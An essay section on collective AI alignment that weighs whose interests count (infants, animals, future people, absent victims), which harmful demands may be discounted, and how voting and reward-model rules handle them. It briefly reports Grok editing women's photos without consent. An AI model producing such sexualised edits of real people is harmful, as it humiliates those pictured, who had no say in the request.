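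One objection to Angell and Huseby's scheme is that rich people with investments in many places would collect extra votes. They answer that the amount of money at stake is a poor measure of how much something matters to a person, and that opposing interests add up too. I expect trouble with this in practice, because a firm that has built its business on an image tool can document its losses far more easily than a woman can document the risk that someone will edit her photo.

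### Having a vote and having one's interests weighed

Infants, animals and people not yet born cannot vote under any of these schemes, but Brighouse and Fleurbaey's more basic principle still covers them. It holds that everyone should have their interests effectively represented in proportion to their stakes. A further requirement is that competent adults should represent themselves, out of respect for their autonomy.

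To have a say, someone must be able to understand the options and express a choice between them, but to have interests that others should weigh, she only needs a life that can go better or worse. A baby can suffer long before she can compare two policies, and a pig can suffer without ever being able to compare them. Someone born in 2150 will probably be as capable of voting as anyone alive now, but she cannot vote today.

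Future people raise another difficulty because today's decisions influence who will exist. In Bowman's collection, Arrhenius imagines giving them "guardian angels" who vote in their interests, and finds that some versions of the all-affected principle then lead to total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being across everyone who ever lives. If guardians may vote for the people they represent to exist, with votes weighted by the well-being those lives would contain, the guardians of a huge population with barely tolerable lives can outvote those of a smaller, much happier one. Counting future people's interests therefore requires deciding whether people who might never exist have any claim to be born.

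Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give the voting share of someone who cannot vote to whichever trustee is most likely to judge her interests correctly. Parents usually know what their child needs now, but they have no special insight into her long-term political interests. On major political questions, Brighouse and Fleurbaey would therefore have the whole electorate represent children, and future generations too, rather than just giving parents extra votes. This is awkward for collective alignment, because a majority of participants that made a harmful demand would also be the trustee for the people it harms.

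People can also use protection as an excuse to withhold a vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey suspect that modern societies are too paternalistic towards people with cognitive disabilities, and would give most or all of the usual rights to those who can largely pursue their own interests. The adult in the photo is owed both a say and protection. She should be able to help decide the general rule, and her interest in her own picture should still count if she is outvoted or was never invited.

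Baum's three design decisions help explain how a project can agree to count someone and still leave her out. The decisions are *standing* (whose views count), *measurement* (how those views are identified) and *aggregation* (how they are combined). Baum argues that designers must make all three at the start because they cannot leave them to the AI. For example, an AI told to ask everyone still needs a definition of "everyone".

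A team might grant infants standing but measure views with a questionnaire, which gives the infants no influence. Another team might measure infants' interests well but combine the results by majority vote, so that adults win whenever the two groups' interests conflict. Baum's definition is about ethical views, which infants don't have. Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, quotes it with "or morally relevant interests" added in brackets, which extends it to infants and animals.

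LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that whether a model is aligned depends on which people we have in mind and what is sacrificed to align it. In predictive policing, for instance, where such systems are already in use, the communities most affected have the least opportunity to correct the model.

### Whose wishes should an AI extrapolate?

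Under Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, an AI would do what people would want if they were better informed. The choice of whom to include is especially important here because a mistake could shape the whole future. On Arbital, Yudkowsky explains why he would include all living humans and nobody else.

He gives three reasons for leaving out other mammals. First, people might be wrong to think that mammals matter morally, and if they are right, their own extrapolated wishes will protect mammals anyway. Second, extrapolated animals might want very strange things, such as to rule over other suffering animals. Third, people disagree about animals, and programmers would be taking sides if they built one view into the AI. Anyone who cares about animals can use their own share of influence to protect them.

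Yudkowsky admits that the first two reasons, taken alone, would also let the AI's builders exclude the rest of humanity. The builders could say that they might be wrong to include other people, or that other people's extrapolated wishes might turn out to be horrible. So the argument rests mainly on the third reason, and on the idea that "everyone alive" is a *Schelling point*, an option people can settle on without negotiating because it is the obvious one. Animals are not sponsoring the project and cannot withdraw their support from it. The dead cannot withdraw support either, and he leaves them out on similar grounds.

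Very young children and uncontacted tribes can't withdraw support either, yet Yudkowsky includes them. He says that ignoring powerless living people would be the act of a "jerk", that they will be present in the future the AI shapes, that their relatives might object, and that including them keeps the boundary simple. These reasons are sensible, but the first two also apply to many animals. A commenter on the Arbital page challenges the political argument differently. If the aim is to avoid conflict, the commenter argues, the obvious approach is to give each person enough influence to keep them from fighting the project. Under that approach, researchers, investors and regulators would get far more than an equal share, and infants would presumably get none.

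Yudkowsky also worries that most people's extrapolated wishes might allow creating artificial people and hurting them. His remedy is to use the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors to approve or reject the result. If it is rejected, the AI tries again without the parts of people's wishes that would show no concern for others if given unchecked power. If the new result is also rejected, the AI shuts down. This protects the artificial people only if the contributors, who are a small group, care about them.

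Moret would extrapolate the wishes of all sentient beings, including any future digital minds. Few people would accept an AI that extrapolated only the wishes of men, or only those of the chief executive of the company that built it. Those men might, on reflection, come to care equally about everyone else, but women would be unwise to rely on that. Moret argues that animals are in a worse position, since humans tend to care less about beings unlike themselves and already inflict enormous suffering on farmed animals for the pleasure of eating them. People's current behaviour is imperfect evidence of what they would want after ideal reflection, but it is hard to think of better evidence.

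The comparison with men and women is weaker for extrapolation, because women's wishes are the same kind of thing as men's. Moret concedes that nobody knows what an extrapolated squirrel would want, and replies that humans also lack the abilities needed to work out their own extrapolated wishes. But a human who had read more and thought longer would still be recognisable, while a squirrel able to assess moral arguments might have little in common with the original animal.

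Moret answers the worry that predators would want violent things by saying that their victims' wish not to suffer would be stronger. This assumes that the AI combines wishes by strength and number, which Baum would treat as a separate decision. Moret's answer also mostly addresses suffering on an astronomical scale, and offers humans less reassurance that vast numbers of small animals would not outvote them on everything else.

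Moret counts new beings only once they exist. If the AI served everyone who would exist after it acted, it could create large numbers of digital minds whose wishes are very easy to satisfy, and then satisfy those. But counting beings only once they exist means the AI could start something harmful before its victims counted. Moret expects it to stop once they did. Protection that began only after the harm had started came too late for the women whose photos Grok edited.

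Moret warns that an AI designed to value digital minds might create many of them and then misjudge their suffering, and that trying to include animals might provoke a backlash that leaves the animals worse off. Moret therefore thinks it unclear whether anyone should try to build the broader version, even though the moral reasons for it are strong.

Much of the disagreement comes from assuming that animals can count only if their wishes are included in the extrapolation. Yudkowsky worries that those wishes might be strange, which is a reason not to give animals a say, but he allows that their welfare may matter. Moret's strongest argument concerns their suffering, which is a reason to protect them. An AI could give weight to a pig's suffering without asking what an idealised pig would want done with the universe. Moret could fairly answer that humans would still decide how much weight to give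 it, and that humans have not treated pigs well.

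## Which demands may be discounted, and on what grounds?

A company that knows whom a demand would hurt still has to decide how much weight to give the demand. It could give it none, because nobody is entitled to have that sort of demand met. Or it could give it full weight and find that someone else's interests outweigh it. The company may refuse in either case, but if the demand was legitimate, it should look for a way to meet part of it.

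In many harmful demands, the harm is a side effect. For example, a participant may want erotica without an age check because it protects her privacy, but she gains nothing if a child uses the feature too.

Other demands are *hostile*. A man wants an image tool to undress his former wife in a photo so that he can send the result to her colleagues. His aim is to humiliate her, so a version of the tool that spared her would be useless to him.

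Sometimes people's vital needs conflict. Suppose a company surveys the public on whether its model should help users work out where someone lives from a photo and a few details. A father whose former wife has abducted their child needs this help badly. A woman hiding with her child from a violent husband needs the model to refuse, and her husband will describe himself as the father of an abducted child. She is also unlikely to take part in the survey, since she has good reason not to give strangers her details.

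One way to tell these cases apart is to ask whether the person would still want the same thing if it harmed no one. The reader of erotica would still want her stories, but the man with the photo would lose interest. In the search for the child, unless someone can check who is asking, the model cannot remove the danger to the woman without failing to help some real fathers.

### Harsanyi on malice

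The economist John Harsanyi was a utilitarian who judged policies by how well they satisfy people's preferences. He thought that each person is the final authority on what is good for them, although people sometimes want things only because they have their facts wrong. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he gives the example of Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he wrongly believes it works better than medicine A. Ron's *informed preference*, the one he would have if he knew the facts and made full use of them, is for A.

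Some harmful demands are like Ron's. A participant who opposes age checks may assume that children rarely reach adult chatbots. If the company shows her evidence to the contrary, she may change her answer, and the company would no longer have a harmful demand from her to discount.

Better information will not remove hatred, however. Gabriel makes this point by citing David Hume, who held that a person can have all the facts, reason well about how to reach a goal, and still have a vicious goal. In the 1970s Harsanyi therefore went further, arguing that sadism, envy, resentment and malice should not count towards the social good at all, even when they survive full information. He reasoned that utilitarians care about other people's preferences out of general goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help him hurt another for the sake of it. On this view, the malicious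 person remains a member of the moral community and his other wishes count as much as anyone's, but his hostile wishes are excluded.

Yudkowsky discounts Fred's wish to murder Steve because Fred would disown it on reflection. Harsanyi's exclusion is firmer, since he would ignore the wish even if Fred reflected for years and still wanted Steve dead.

The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart, by contrast, thought that no pleasure is bad in itself, not even a sadist's, and that sadism is bad because of what it leads to. On this view, a victim's protection depends on how many people enjoy her suffering. Her suffering will usually outweigh one sadist's enjoyment, but an image posted online can entertain a hundred thousand people, and if enough people were amused, their amusement would justify her humiliation. Harsanyi's exclusion prevents this because it gives no weight to their enjoyment of her humiliation,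 however many of them there are.

Harsanyi's list of preferences to exclude is less secure than his argument for excluding them. The list includes resentment, but if a woman wants the company to ban the men who edited her photo because she resents them, it would be odd to ignore her for that reason. Harsanyi admitted that he had no general theory of which interests are legitimate and left the problem for another occasion.

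### Dworkin on wishes about other people

Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, proposed a much wider exclusion in a February 1976 essay in The New York Review of Books. He wanted to explain why the University of Texas Law School was wrong to refuse admission to a black applicant named Sweatt in the 1940s. The refusal harmed Sweatt, but the school could have replied that it made the community better off on balance, because commercial law firms would lose business if they hired black lawyers, and former students would stop giving money to an integrated school. Dworkin thought these predictions might well have been accurate, but he wanted to show that they would not have justified the policy even if they were.

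Dworkin distinguished *personal preferences*, which are for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, from *external preferences*, which are about what other people should get. He argued that a utilitarian argument treats people as equals only if it leaves external preferences out.

One of Dworkin's examples is a town that can afford either a swimming pool or a theatre. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 40 residents want to swim, 50 want to see plays, and another 20 would use neither but think the theatre immoral. The pool wins by 60 to 50 if everyone's preference counts, but the theatre wins by 50 to 40 if only personal preferences count. Dworkin objected to the first count because the theatregoers lose over what their neighbours think of them. He also objected to counting favourable external preferences. If the 20 instead admired swimmers, the swimmers would benefit from their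 admirers' preferences as well as their own, which he called a form of double counting.

The two sorts of preference are often hard to separate. A white student's preference for white classmates looks personal, since it concerns who he studies with, but he may hold it because he despises black people. Dworkin would not count a preference like this either. He said that where there is prejudice against a group, a utilitarian argument for disadvantaging that group is unfair unless the same disadvantage would have been justified without the prejudice, and he thought nobody could ever show that in Texas.

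A reader objected that welfare programmes and charity also depend on external preferences. Dworkin replied in The New York Review of Books that July that there is nothing wrong with having such preferences, and that nobody could be a liberal without them. He was criticising officials who treat the popularity of a preference as a justification. In his view, an official may defend a welfare programme on the grounds that it is fair or that it satisfies people's personal preferences, but its popularity does not make it more just, even though it makes the programme easier to pass.

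This has awkward consequences for collective alignment, because a constitution for an AI model consists largely of rules about how the model should treat everybody. The people in OpenAI's survey who wanted the model to challenge a manager's prejudice against women were expressing an external preference, unless they expected to apply for a job with him. On Dworkin's view, the company should ask whether those participants were right, not how many of them there were. It could still use a survey to learn what people want for themselves and to collect arguments it had overlooked, but even 90% support would not add to a principle's authority.

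### Hart's reply

The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart criticised this theory in a 1979 essay, which appears in Nino's collection *Rights* (1992). Dworkin had used the distinction to explain why people have rights to particular freedoms, such as freedom of speech. These are the freedoms that external preferences are likely to defeat if decisions depend on a majority vote or a calculation of general welfare. Hart pointed out that people's rights would then depend on their neighbours' prejudices. As a society became more tolerant of gay people, for example, their right to live as they chose would gradually disappear, because no hostile majority would threaten it. The theory would also fail to help the subjects of a tyrant who never appealed to votes or general welfare. Hart allowed that Dworkin could answer the point about tyranny by saying that he was writing for modern Western democracies.

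Hart also rejected the charge of double counting. If a swimmer's neighbour wants her to have a pool and the town considers both their preferences, each of them is counted once. A town that ignored the neighbour's preference would not be counting him at all.

Because Dworkin's argument depends on prejudice, it protects women from the photo tool if most of its users despise the women they undress, but not if the users feel no ill will and simply want the pictures for themselves, even though the pictures are identical. Hart preferred a more natural view, that some freedoms are too important to an individual's life to give up for a gain in general welfare, however fairly that gain is calculated. A woman's control over sexual images of herself is a good candidate, but someone then has to argue that it is important enough, and Dworkin had hoped to avoid that sort of controversy.

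### Sen's paradox

A protected sphere of this kind can conflict with a vote even when the vote is unanimous. The economist Amartya Sen proved this in 1970 with a story about two men and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel then notorious for its sex scenes. Prude thinks the book is filth and Lewd would love to read it. There are three options, which the men rank as follows:

| | Prude's ranking | Lewd's ranking |
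|---|---|---|
| Best | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it |
| Middle | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Worst | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude would rather suffer through the book himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would enjoy the book, but he would enjoy Prude's discomfort more.

Now suppose that society respects each man's choice about his own reading and also respects any preference that both men share.

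1. If the choice is between Prude reading the book and nobody reading it, only Prude's reading is at stake, so he decides. "Nobody reads it" beats "Prude reads it".
2. If the choice is between Lewd reading the book and nobody reading it, Lewd decides. "Lewd reads it" beats "nobody reads it".
3. Both men rank "Prude reads it" above "Lewd reads it", so "Prude reads it" beats "Lewd reads it".

Sen proved that no rule can always find a best option if it must handle any set of individual rankings, follow every unanimous preference, and let at least two people each decide one private matter. For some sets of rankings, every option loses to another, and society has no acceptable choice.

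Dworkin's filter removes the conflict in this case. If each man's ranking reflects only what he himself reads, Prude wants not to read the book and Lewd wants to read it, so Lewd should have it. Sen concluded that unanimity should sometimes give way, depending on why people hold the preferences they share. He later suggested that someone who respects other people's freedom might keep a nosy preference but not want it to count. Some critics answered that the two men could sign a contract in which Prude agrees to read the book and Lewd agrees not to. Each would then give up his own right voluntarily, but a woman has no chance to do that when a stranger uploads her photo.

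Everyone affected in Sen's story is present, and neither man's reading injures the other. Their shared wish is still a poor reason to make Prude read the book. Unanimous support among an image tool's users is an even weaker reason to allow the edits, because the person whose private sphere is at stake has no vote. Thomas Cederborg has proposed a rule for AI that would give each person influence over wishes that concern her.

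### What others could reasonably reject

Harsanyi and Dworkin both start with a sum of preferences and remove the ones that seem not to belong. John Rawls thought this order was wrong. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he argued that people should first agree on fair principles and then form their plans within them. Someone who discovers he enjoys seeing other people with less freedom has no claim to that enjoyment, however strong it is, because satisfying it would break a principle he would have accepted in advance.

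In his later work, Rawls called people *reasonable* if they are ready to propose fair terms of cooperation and keep to them as long as others do. Reasonable people also accept that others who think carefully may disagree with them about religion or how to live. On this account, the dispute about erotica is mostly among reasonable people. The man who wants to humiliate his former wife proposes terms he would never accept for himself, so he cannot complain that the company gave his demand no weight.

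Calling someone unreasonable need not mean silencing him. The political philosopher Jonathan Quong argued in 2004 that unreasonable citizens keep the ordinary rights and benefits of citizenship, but have no right to use those freedoms to undermine other people's standing as free and equal. In his view, a just society also doesn't have to find principles that they would accept. A company that followed Quong would discount the man's hostile demand but still count his views on other matters, such as how the model should handle medical questions.

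T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) offers a test for the harder cases, in which nobody wants anything hateful. Under this test, an act is wrong if any set of principles that permitted it could reasonably be rejected by somebody. To apply the test, one compares the objections that individuals in different positions would have to each possible rule. In Scanlon's best-known example, Jones is trapped under equipment at a television station and is receiving painful electric shocks. The staff could free him by switching off the transmitter for fifteen minutes, which would interrupt a World Cup match. Millions of viewers would be annoyed, but none of them has an objection nearly as strong as Jones's. The test does not allow their objections to be added together, so the staff should free him.

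In the stake-weighted vote described earlier, enough users with small gains could outvote twenty women with very large losses. Scanlon's test would prevent this however many users there were, because each would have to show that losing one use of an image tool is worse for him than a fake nude is for the woman in it.

Erotica is more difficult because the harm is uncertain. An age check is a small inconvenience to every adult, but without one each child faces a modest risk of something worse. Philosophers who share Scanlon's approach disagree about whether to weigh a child's objection by the full harm she might suffer or by that harm multiplied by its probability. If the full harm always counted, almost any activity that occasionally kills a bystander would be wrong, including driving. Scanlon answered that people may do risky things if they take reasonable precautions. OpenAI's decision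 to postpone erotica until it had better safeguards fits this fairly well, as long as the safeguards work.

It would be a mistake to discount either side when vital needs conflict. In Dworkin's example, a parent has one dose of medicine left for two children with the same disease, which is killing one and making the other uncomfortable. Tossing a coin would give the children equal chances but would not show them equal concern. If both were dying, tossing a coin might be the best the parent could do.

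The claims of the father of the abducted child and the woman in hiding are closer to those of two dying children, but the father can go to the police, who can check a custody order before they search for anyone. The woman has no remedy once her husband has her address. So the model could refuse to find the address and instead help the father prepare his report to the police. This is little comfort to a father whose local police are useless, and he has lost something important through no fault of his own. The company should therefore tell participants that it turned down a serious claim, and should not describe his demand as misuse.

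### Testing the filters

Neither Harsanyi's filter nor Dworkin's removes most of the demands that would harm absent parties, and Dworkin's also removes some that would protect them:

| What the participant wants | Harsanyi's exclusion of malice | Dworkin's exclusion of external preferences |
|---|---|---|
| A fake nude of a former wife, to humiliate her | Removes it | Removes it |
| A fake nude of a stranger, for private enjoyment | Leaves it in | Probably leaves it in |
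| Erotica without an age check, for her own reading | Leaves it in | Leaves it in |
| Help finding his abducted child | Leaves it in | Leaves most of it in |
| A rule that the model should discourage cruelty to pigs | Leaves it in | Removes it |

The stranger's photo is a borderline case for Dworkin. A man who wants the picture may think of this as a preference about what he looks at. One could reply that he is also deciding what happens to the stranger's image. One could also reply that he would not want the picture if he did not already think of women as things to look at, which would make his preference resemble the white student's wish for white classmates. But the second reply makes her protection depend on a theory about his psychology, and the erotica reader has no such attitude.

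Excluding concern for the pigs is more serious. Harsanyi eventually went as far as Dworkin. In a note to the paper that discusses Ron's pneumonia, he wrote that *all* external preferences should be left out of the social total. This does little harm in his scheme, because the total is supposed to include the interests of everyone affected. If it already includes a pig's suffering, also counting a vegetarian's concern for the pig would favour animals with more admirers, such as dogs. But a survey of adults doesn't count the pig's suffering, and the vegetarian's concern may be all that represents the pig's interests. A company that removed external preferences from such a survey, and did nothing else, would leave infants, animals and future people worse off than if it had counted every answer. It should remove benevolent external preferences only if it includes the interests of absent parties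 in some other way.

Applying either filter also requires knowing why a participant wants something. A rater who picks one answer over another gives no reason. A survey can ask for reasons, as OpenAI's did, but once participants know that their demands will be discounted for hostile reasons, they have an incentive to give more acceptable ones. The man who wants to humiliate his former wife can write about artistic freedom, while someone who admits to a grudge has his demand discounted. Texas could likewise have given alumni donations as its reason.

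People also don't always know their own motives. In a 1978 essay that Nino also reprints, Scanlon considers whether someone may refuse to save another person because the death would bring advantages. A rule could allow the refusal if the advantages were for the general good and forbid it if they were purely selfish. Scanlon thought we shouldn't rely on people to tell the difference in their own case, because they have such tempting reasons to want others out of the way.

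Goodin, who wrote about the all-affected principle, defended filters in 1986, which he called *laundering preferences*. He distinguished input filters, which ignore certain preferences before anyone adds them up, from output filters, such as rights, which rule out certain results whatever the total. He also observed that people often launder their own preferences when they have to defend them in public, because "I would enjoy it" is unlikely to persuade strangers. This helps more when it changes what people ask for than when it changes only how they describe it.

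With an output filter, the company asks what would happen, and to whom, if it granted the demand, which avoids most of the difficulty with motives. A woman whose photo ends up on a pornography site suffers much the same injury whether the man who made the picture hated her or never thought about her. People outside the company can also check claims about effects in ways they cannot check claims about a stranger's motives.

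Judging demands by their effects again raises Arrhenius's problem of which effects should count. A model that helps a new café write its advertisements, for example, may ruin the café across the road. The company has to decide which effects count, and its authority to do so can be challenged.

Motives still matter in one case, when a company weighs a demand's benefits against its harms. It then has to decide whether a hundred thousand people's enjoyment of one woman's humiliation counts as a benefit. Under Harsanyi's exclusion it does not, and that is the right answer, even though the exclusion is a poor way of detecting harmful demands.

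A company could begin by assuming that everyone has the most charitable motive available. Even if all the users of the photo tool want pictures for private enjoyment and will never share them, the pictures can still leak, the woman still hasn't agreed to them, and her objection is still stronger than any one user's. The demand therefore fails, and the company hasn't had to work out the users' real motives. If a demand passes on charitable assumptions but would be dangerous if a hostile user made it, as with finding an address, the company can look for a safeguard that works whoever is asking.

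### How writers on AI use these arguments

Gabriel applies Dworkin's concern to AI alignment by considering a system that infers what people want from their behaviour. He warns that such a system would pick up malice, as well as preferences about how other people should live, including their sex lives. It would also learn from people who have adapted to bad treatment and no longer ask for anything better. Harsanyi and Dworkin worried mainly about demands that count for too much, but this adaptation is a reason to think that some count for too little. A woman who expects strangers to harass her online may ask for very little protection when surveyed, but that is not good evidence that she needs little.

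Gabriel does not think replacing preferences with interests would be enough. Punishing an innocent scapegoat to prevent a riot might serve a society's collective interest, but it would still be wrong. He would rather align AI with principles that people with different moral beliefs could all see as fair. One way to look for them is Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, behind which people choose principles without knowing their place in society. Someone who did not know whether she would be the user of an image tool or the woman in the photo would have a strong reason to require the woman's permission. Gabriel suggests that people behind the veil would want safe systems, would rule out actions that benefit nobody, and might give priority to whoever is worst off.

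*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) goes further and argues that alignment should not aim to combine people's preferences, because satisfying those combined preferences may not match people's welfare or what is morally acceptable. It also objects that current methods confuse a rater's judgement about whether an answer meets a particular standard with her overall preference. A rater who marks down a sexualised picture may dislike it, or she may think that a decent assistant would not have made it. A reward model records both as the same lower score, so a developer who wanted to apply Dworkin's filter afterwards could not tell them apart. A survey could separate them by asking both "What would you like the model to do for you?" and "What should the model do when anyone asks for this?"

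Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that each AI system should follow standards suited to its role instead of combined preferences. Everyone with a relevant stake would negotiate and agree on these standards, which might differ between a system that edits photographs and one that gives medical advice. This would deal with hostile demands quite well, since the likely victims would not agree to them.

Gabriel and Geoff Keeling reach a similar position in a 2025 paper on alignment as the fair treatment of claims. They would align models with principles that come out of a fair process. They argue that following the user's intentions, or even being helpful, honest and harmless, is not enough, because neither standard explains how to justify a model's behaviour to everyone it affects. On this view a user's request is one claim among several, and a model that served its user perfectly but harmed an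 outsider would be misaligned. The woman in the photo would have to show only that the user had no adequate justification to offer her, not that he was malicious.

Negotiation and agreement are harder to arrange for a six-month-old or a pig. Scanlon's test can be adapted to them because it depends on what someone *could* reasonably reject, and another person can try to judge that for a baby. He considered extending it to animals by imagining a trustee who objects on the animal's behalf. This trustee has no interests of her own and understands the animal perfectly, which will not be true of anyone a company appoints.

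## Can a voting or bargaining rule protect people who are absent?

A good rule for combining participants' answers is not enough to protect those who gave none, and the proof is short. A company might hope to rely on such a rule because it is hard to find someone who can speak reliably for an infant or a pig. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, offers many such rules, and some protect outvoted minorities well.

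### Why no rule is enough by itself

Suppose a company asks 1,000 adults whether its chatbot should write erotica. The company's age check might stop almost every child, or it might let thousands through. The participants don't know which is true and are thinking about their own reading, so they give the same answers either way.

A voting rule $f$ turns a list of answers $R$ into a decision $f(R)$. If the answers are the same in both worlds ($R_1 = R_2$), the decision is too ($f(R_1) = f(R_2)$), however much the harm to children differs. Allowing the erotica fails to protect children in the second world, while forbidding it deprives adults of something almost harmless in the first. A randomised rule has the same problem, because it gives each decision the same probability in both worlds. Negotiation doesn't help either if the negotiators know and care only about what the participants want.

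Protection therefore has to come from something other than the rule. Participants may learn about the harm and care about it, which would change their answers. A stand-in may answer for the children, or measure the harm and include it in the count. Or the company may set a fixed limit, which applies in both worlds and leaves adults somewhat worse off in the first. The choice of rule still matters because it can strengthen or weaken the effect of any concern participants have.

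*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that pooled answers can hide harm even to the people who gave them. For example, two populations of raters might each pick a compliant answer over a refusal 50% of the time. In the first population, everyone is indifferent. In the second, three-quarters of the raters pick compliance 66% of the time and the rest pick it 2% of the time, which also averages 50%. By the Bradley–Terry formula, each rater in the larger group gains about 0.66 points from compliance and each of the others loses about 3.9. The second population loses almost half a point per person on average and the first loses nothing, yet their pooled ratings are identical. Halpern and colleagues report that asking each rater for two comparisons instead of one can reveal such differences under fairly mild conditions, but this remedy works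 only for people who rate answers.

### Group-aware consensus

The rule that Huang and colleagues used in 2023, which multiplies the opinion groups' rates of agreement, is called *group-aware consensus*:

$$GAC(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

Here $P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$ is the estimated chance that a random member of group $g$ agrees with statement $s$. Software placed the participants on a two-dimensional map according to their votes and split them into two groups, the larger with about 65% of the voters. The cut-off for entering the constitution was 0.723, so a statement supported by 90% of one group and 85% of the other would be included with a score of 0.765.

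Now suppose that 95% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one want the model to refuse sexual edits of real people's photos. The statement scores 0.57 and fails, although about 83% of all voters support it. A demand to *allow* the edits would also fail with the same support in each group. The rule is meant to block divisive demands like that one, but its formula doesn't distinguish demands that would harm people from those that would protect them.

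Unsure voters also make it harder for a statement to score well. Participants could agree, disagree or pass, and only agreement raises the score. Someone who has never thought about farmed fish and passes on a statement about them lowers its score as much as someone who disagrees with it.

Adding a third group, made up of children's advocates, could keep harmful permissions out of the constitution but could not help protections get in. Each statement's score would be multiplied by the share of advocates who agreed with it. If 10% agreed with a harmful permission that had scored 0.765, its score would drop to about 0.08, but a protective statement at 0.57 would stay at 0.57 even if every advocate agreed. If neither passed, the constitution would contain no rule about the matter, and the model would do whatever the rest of its training had led it to do. The advocates' veto would therefore protect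 children only if the company had decided beforehand that the model refuses unless a permission passes.

The result also depends on how many groups the software finds. Three groups that each agree at 90% give a score of 0.729, which is just enough, while four give 0.656, which is too low. Huang and colleagues mention an alternative that keeps every statement and gives those with higher scores more influence on training. The protection at 0.57 would then have had some effect, but so would a harmful demand with the same score.

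### How ordinary training counts the ratings

A developer who trains a model on human ratings may in effect be holding an election without thinking of it as one. Halpern and colleagues set out a theorem showing that, under ideal conditions, the reward model ranks answers exactly as a Borda count would. These conditions are unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any score. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a random rater prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative.

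The reason is fairly simple. When the reward model fits the ratings as well as it can, its predictions for each answer $y$ satisfy

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\sigma(r(y) - r(z))\right]$$

where $r$ is the score, $z$ is a randomly chosen alternative, and $\sigma$ converts a lead in points into a chance of winning, as in the Bradley–Terry formula. In other words, an answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate against the same alternatives, the scores must put the answers in the same order as the Borda count.

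Suppose a user asks an image tool to undress a stranger, and 100 raters compare three responses. The tool could comply, offer a harmless edit instead, or refuse outright. Sixty raters like compliance best, then the harmless edit, then refusal. The other forty like the harmless edit best, then refusal, then compliance. Compliance wins 60% of its comparisons. The harmless edit wins 40% against compliance and 100% against refusal, an average of 70%, so ordinary training favours it. Other treatments of the same raters' preferences give a different result:

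| What the developer does | Response that comes first |
|---|---|
| Trains on the raw comparisons | Harmless edit |
| Replaces each pair's ratings with the majority's choice, then trains | Compliance |
| Adds three near-copies of the compliant response, then trains on the raw comparisons | Compliance |
| Uses Nash learning, which looks for the policy that does best against its toughest rival | Compliance |

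Many prominent projects take the second approach, which treats disagreement as noise. The third can easily happen by accident, because language models tend to produce the same answer in many slightly different wordings. Four versions of compliance each win 54% of their comparisons, counting ties among themselves as half, while the harmless edit wins 52%. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that resemble many others, though someone must first decide which answers count as similar.

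The Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable. This helps the stranger here because forty raters objected to undressing her. If all 100 had ranked compliance first, it would have won under every method in the table. Even unanimous concern for her may not be reflected in a reward model's ranking. Real reward models score millions of answers with the same limited set of parameters, and researchers have proved for a simple kind of reward model that the best overall fit can sometimes rank an answer above one that every rater preferred to it.

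*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) compares the same training to a lottery in which the model handles each request by picking a rater at random and following that rater's choice. The trained model and the lottery have the same average effect on people's welfare, assuming that people's preferences depend in a simple, additive way on measurable features of the answers. The lottery never picks the woman in the photo, because she rated nothing.

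### What proportional rules owe a group with a harmful demand

Some rules are designed to give every sizeable group a share of the result. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) use a language model to write a short list of statements that represents a population's opinions. With $n$ people and $k$ statements, the method matches each statement to about $n/k$ people, so five statements for 100 people would represent about 20 people each.

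The method guarantees *balanced justified representation*. If everyone in a group of at least $n/k$ people would rate some possible statement at a given level or higher, the method must match at least one of them with a statement that he or she rates at that level or higher. In a trial on abortion policy, 84 out of 100 Americans said that the statement they were matched with captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". Five participants gave the top rating to a statement on a rival list that called for criminalising abortion in all cases, but not to the statement they were matched with. The guarantee did not cover these five because it applied only to groups of at least 20.

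Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia's follow-up, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), extends the idea to the length of the text. If nine people hold one opinion and one holds the opposite, the majority's opinion should get nine-tenths of the text.

So if 20 of the 100 participants want a tool that undresses strangers, and agree on the wording, the list should reflect their view. This is right for a summary of public opinion, since the company needs to know how many people want such a tool. It would be a bad way to write a constitution, because a fifth of the participants could claim a fifth of the rules, whatever those rules did to other people. Boehmer and colleagues say their work should at most inform decisions, not automate them.

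Because infants do not participate, proportional rules guarantee them no share of the statements. To claim one statement in five on infants' behalf, advocates would need to make up 200 of 1,000 participants and agree with one another.

### Protecting whoever does worst

Wojtowicz and colleagues also show how a developer could maximise participants' total welfare while keeping each of them above a chosen floor. The strictest version, called *max-min*, makes the worst-off participant as well off as possible. They tested various rules on 2,387 people's ratings of chatbot answers. Ordinary training left some of these people worse off than if the model had chosen its answers at random. Floors limited these losses but lowered average welfare.

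For absent parties, everything depends on who is in the calculation. Suppose five participants badly want the photo edits and the other 95 mildly dislike the idea. The invented numbers below compare each person's welfare with what a coin toss between allowing and refusing would give:

| | Allow the edits | Refuse them |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the 5 keen users | +10 | −10 |
| Each of the 95 others | −1 | +1 |
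| Total | −45 | +45 |
| Worst-off participant | −1 | −10 |

Adding up the respondents' scores favours refusing, but max-min, which picks the option that is best for the worst-off respondent, favours allowing, because a refusal leaves the keen users worse off than anyone else in the survey. If the company requires that nobody's score fall below zero and lets the model vary its behaviour, the model must comply exactly half the time, since any other rate puts somebody below zero. The keen users, five people out of 100, would then get half of what they asked for. A real system would cover many questions and could compensate the keen users on others, which would soften this result.

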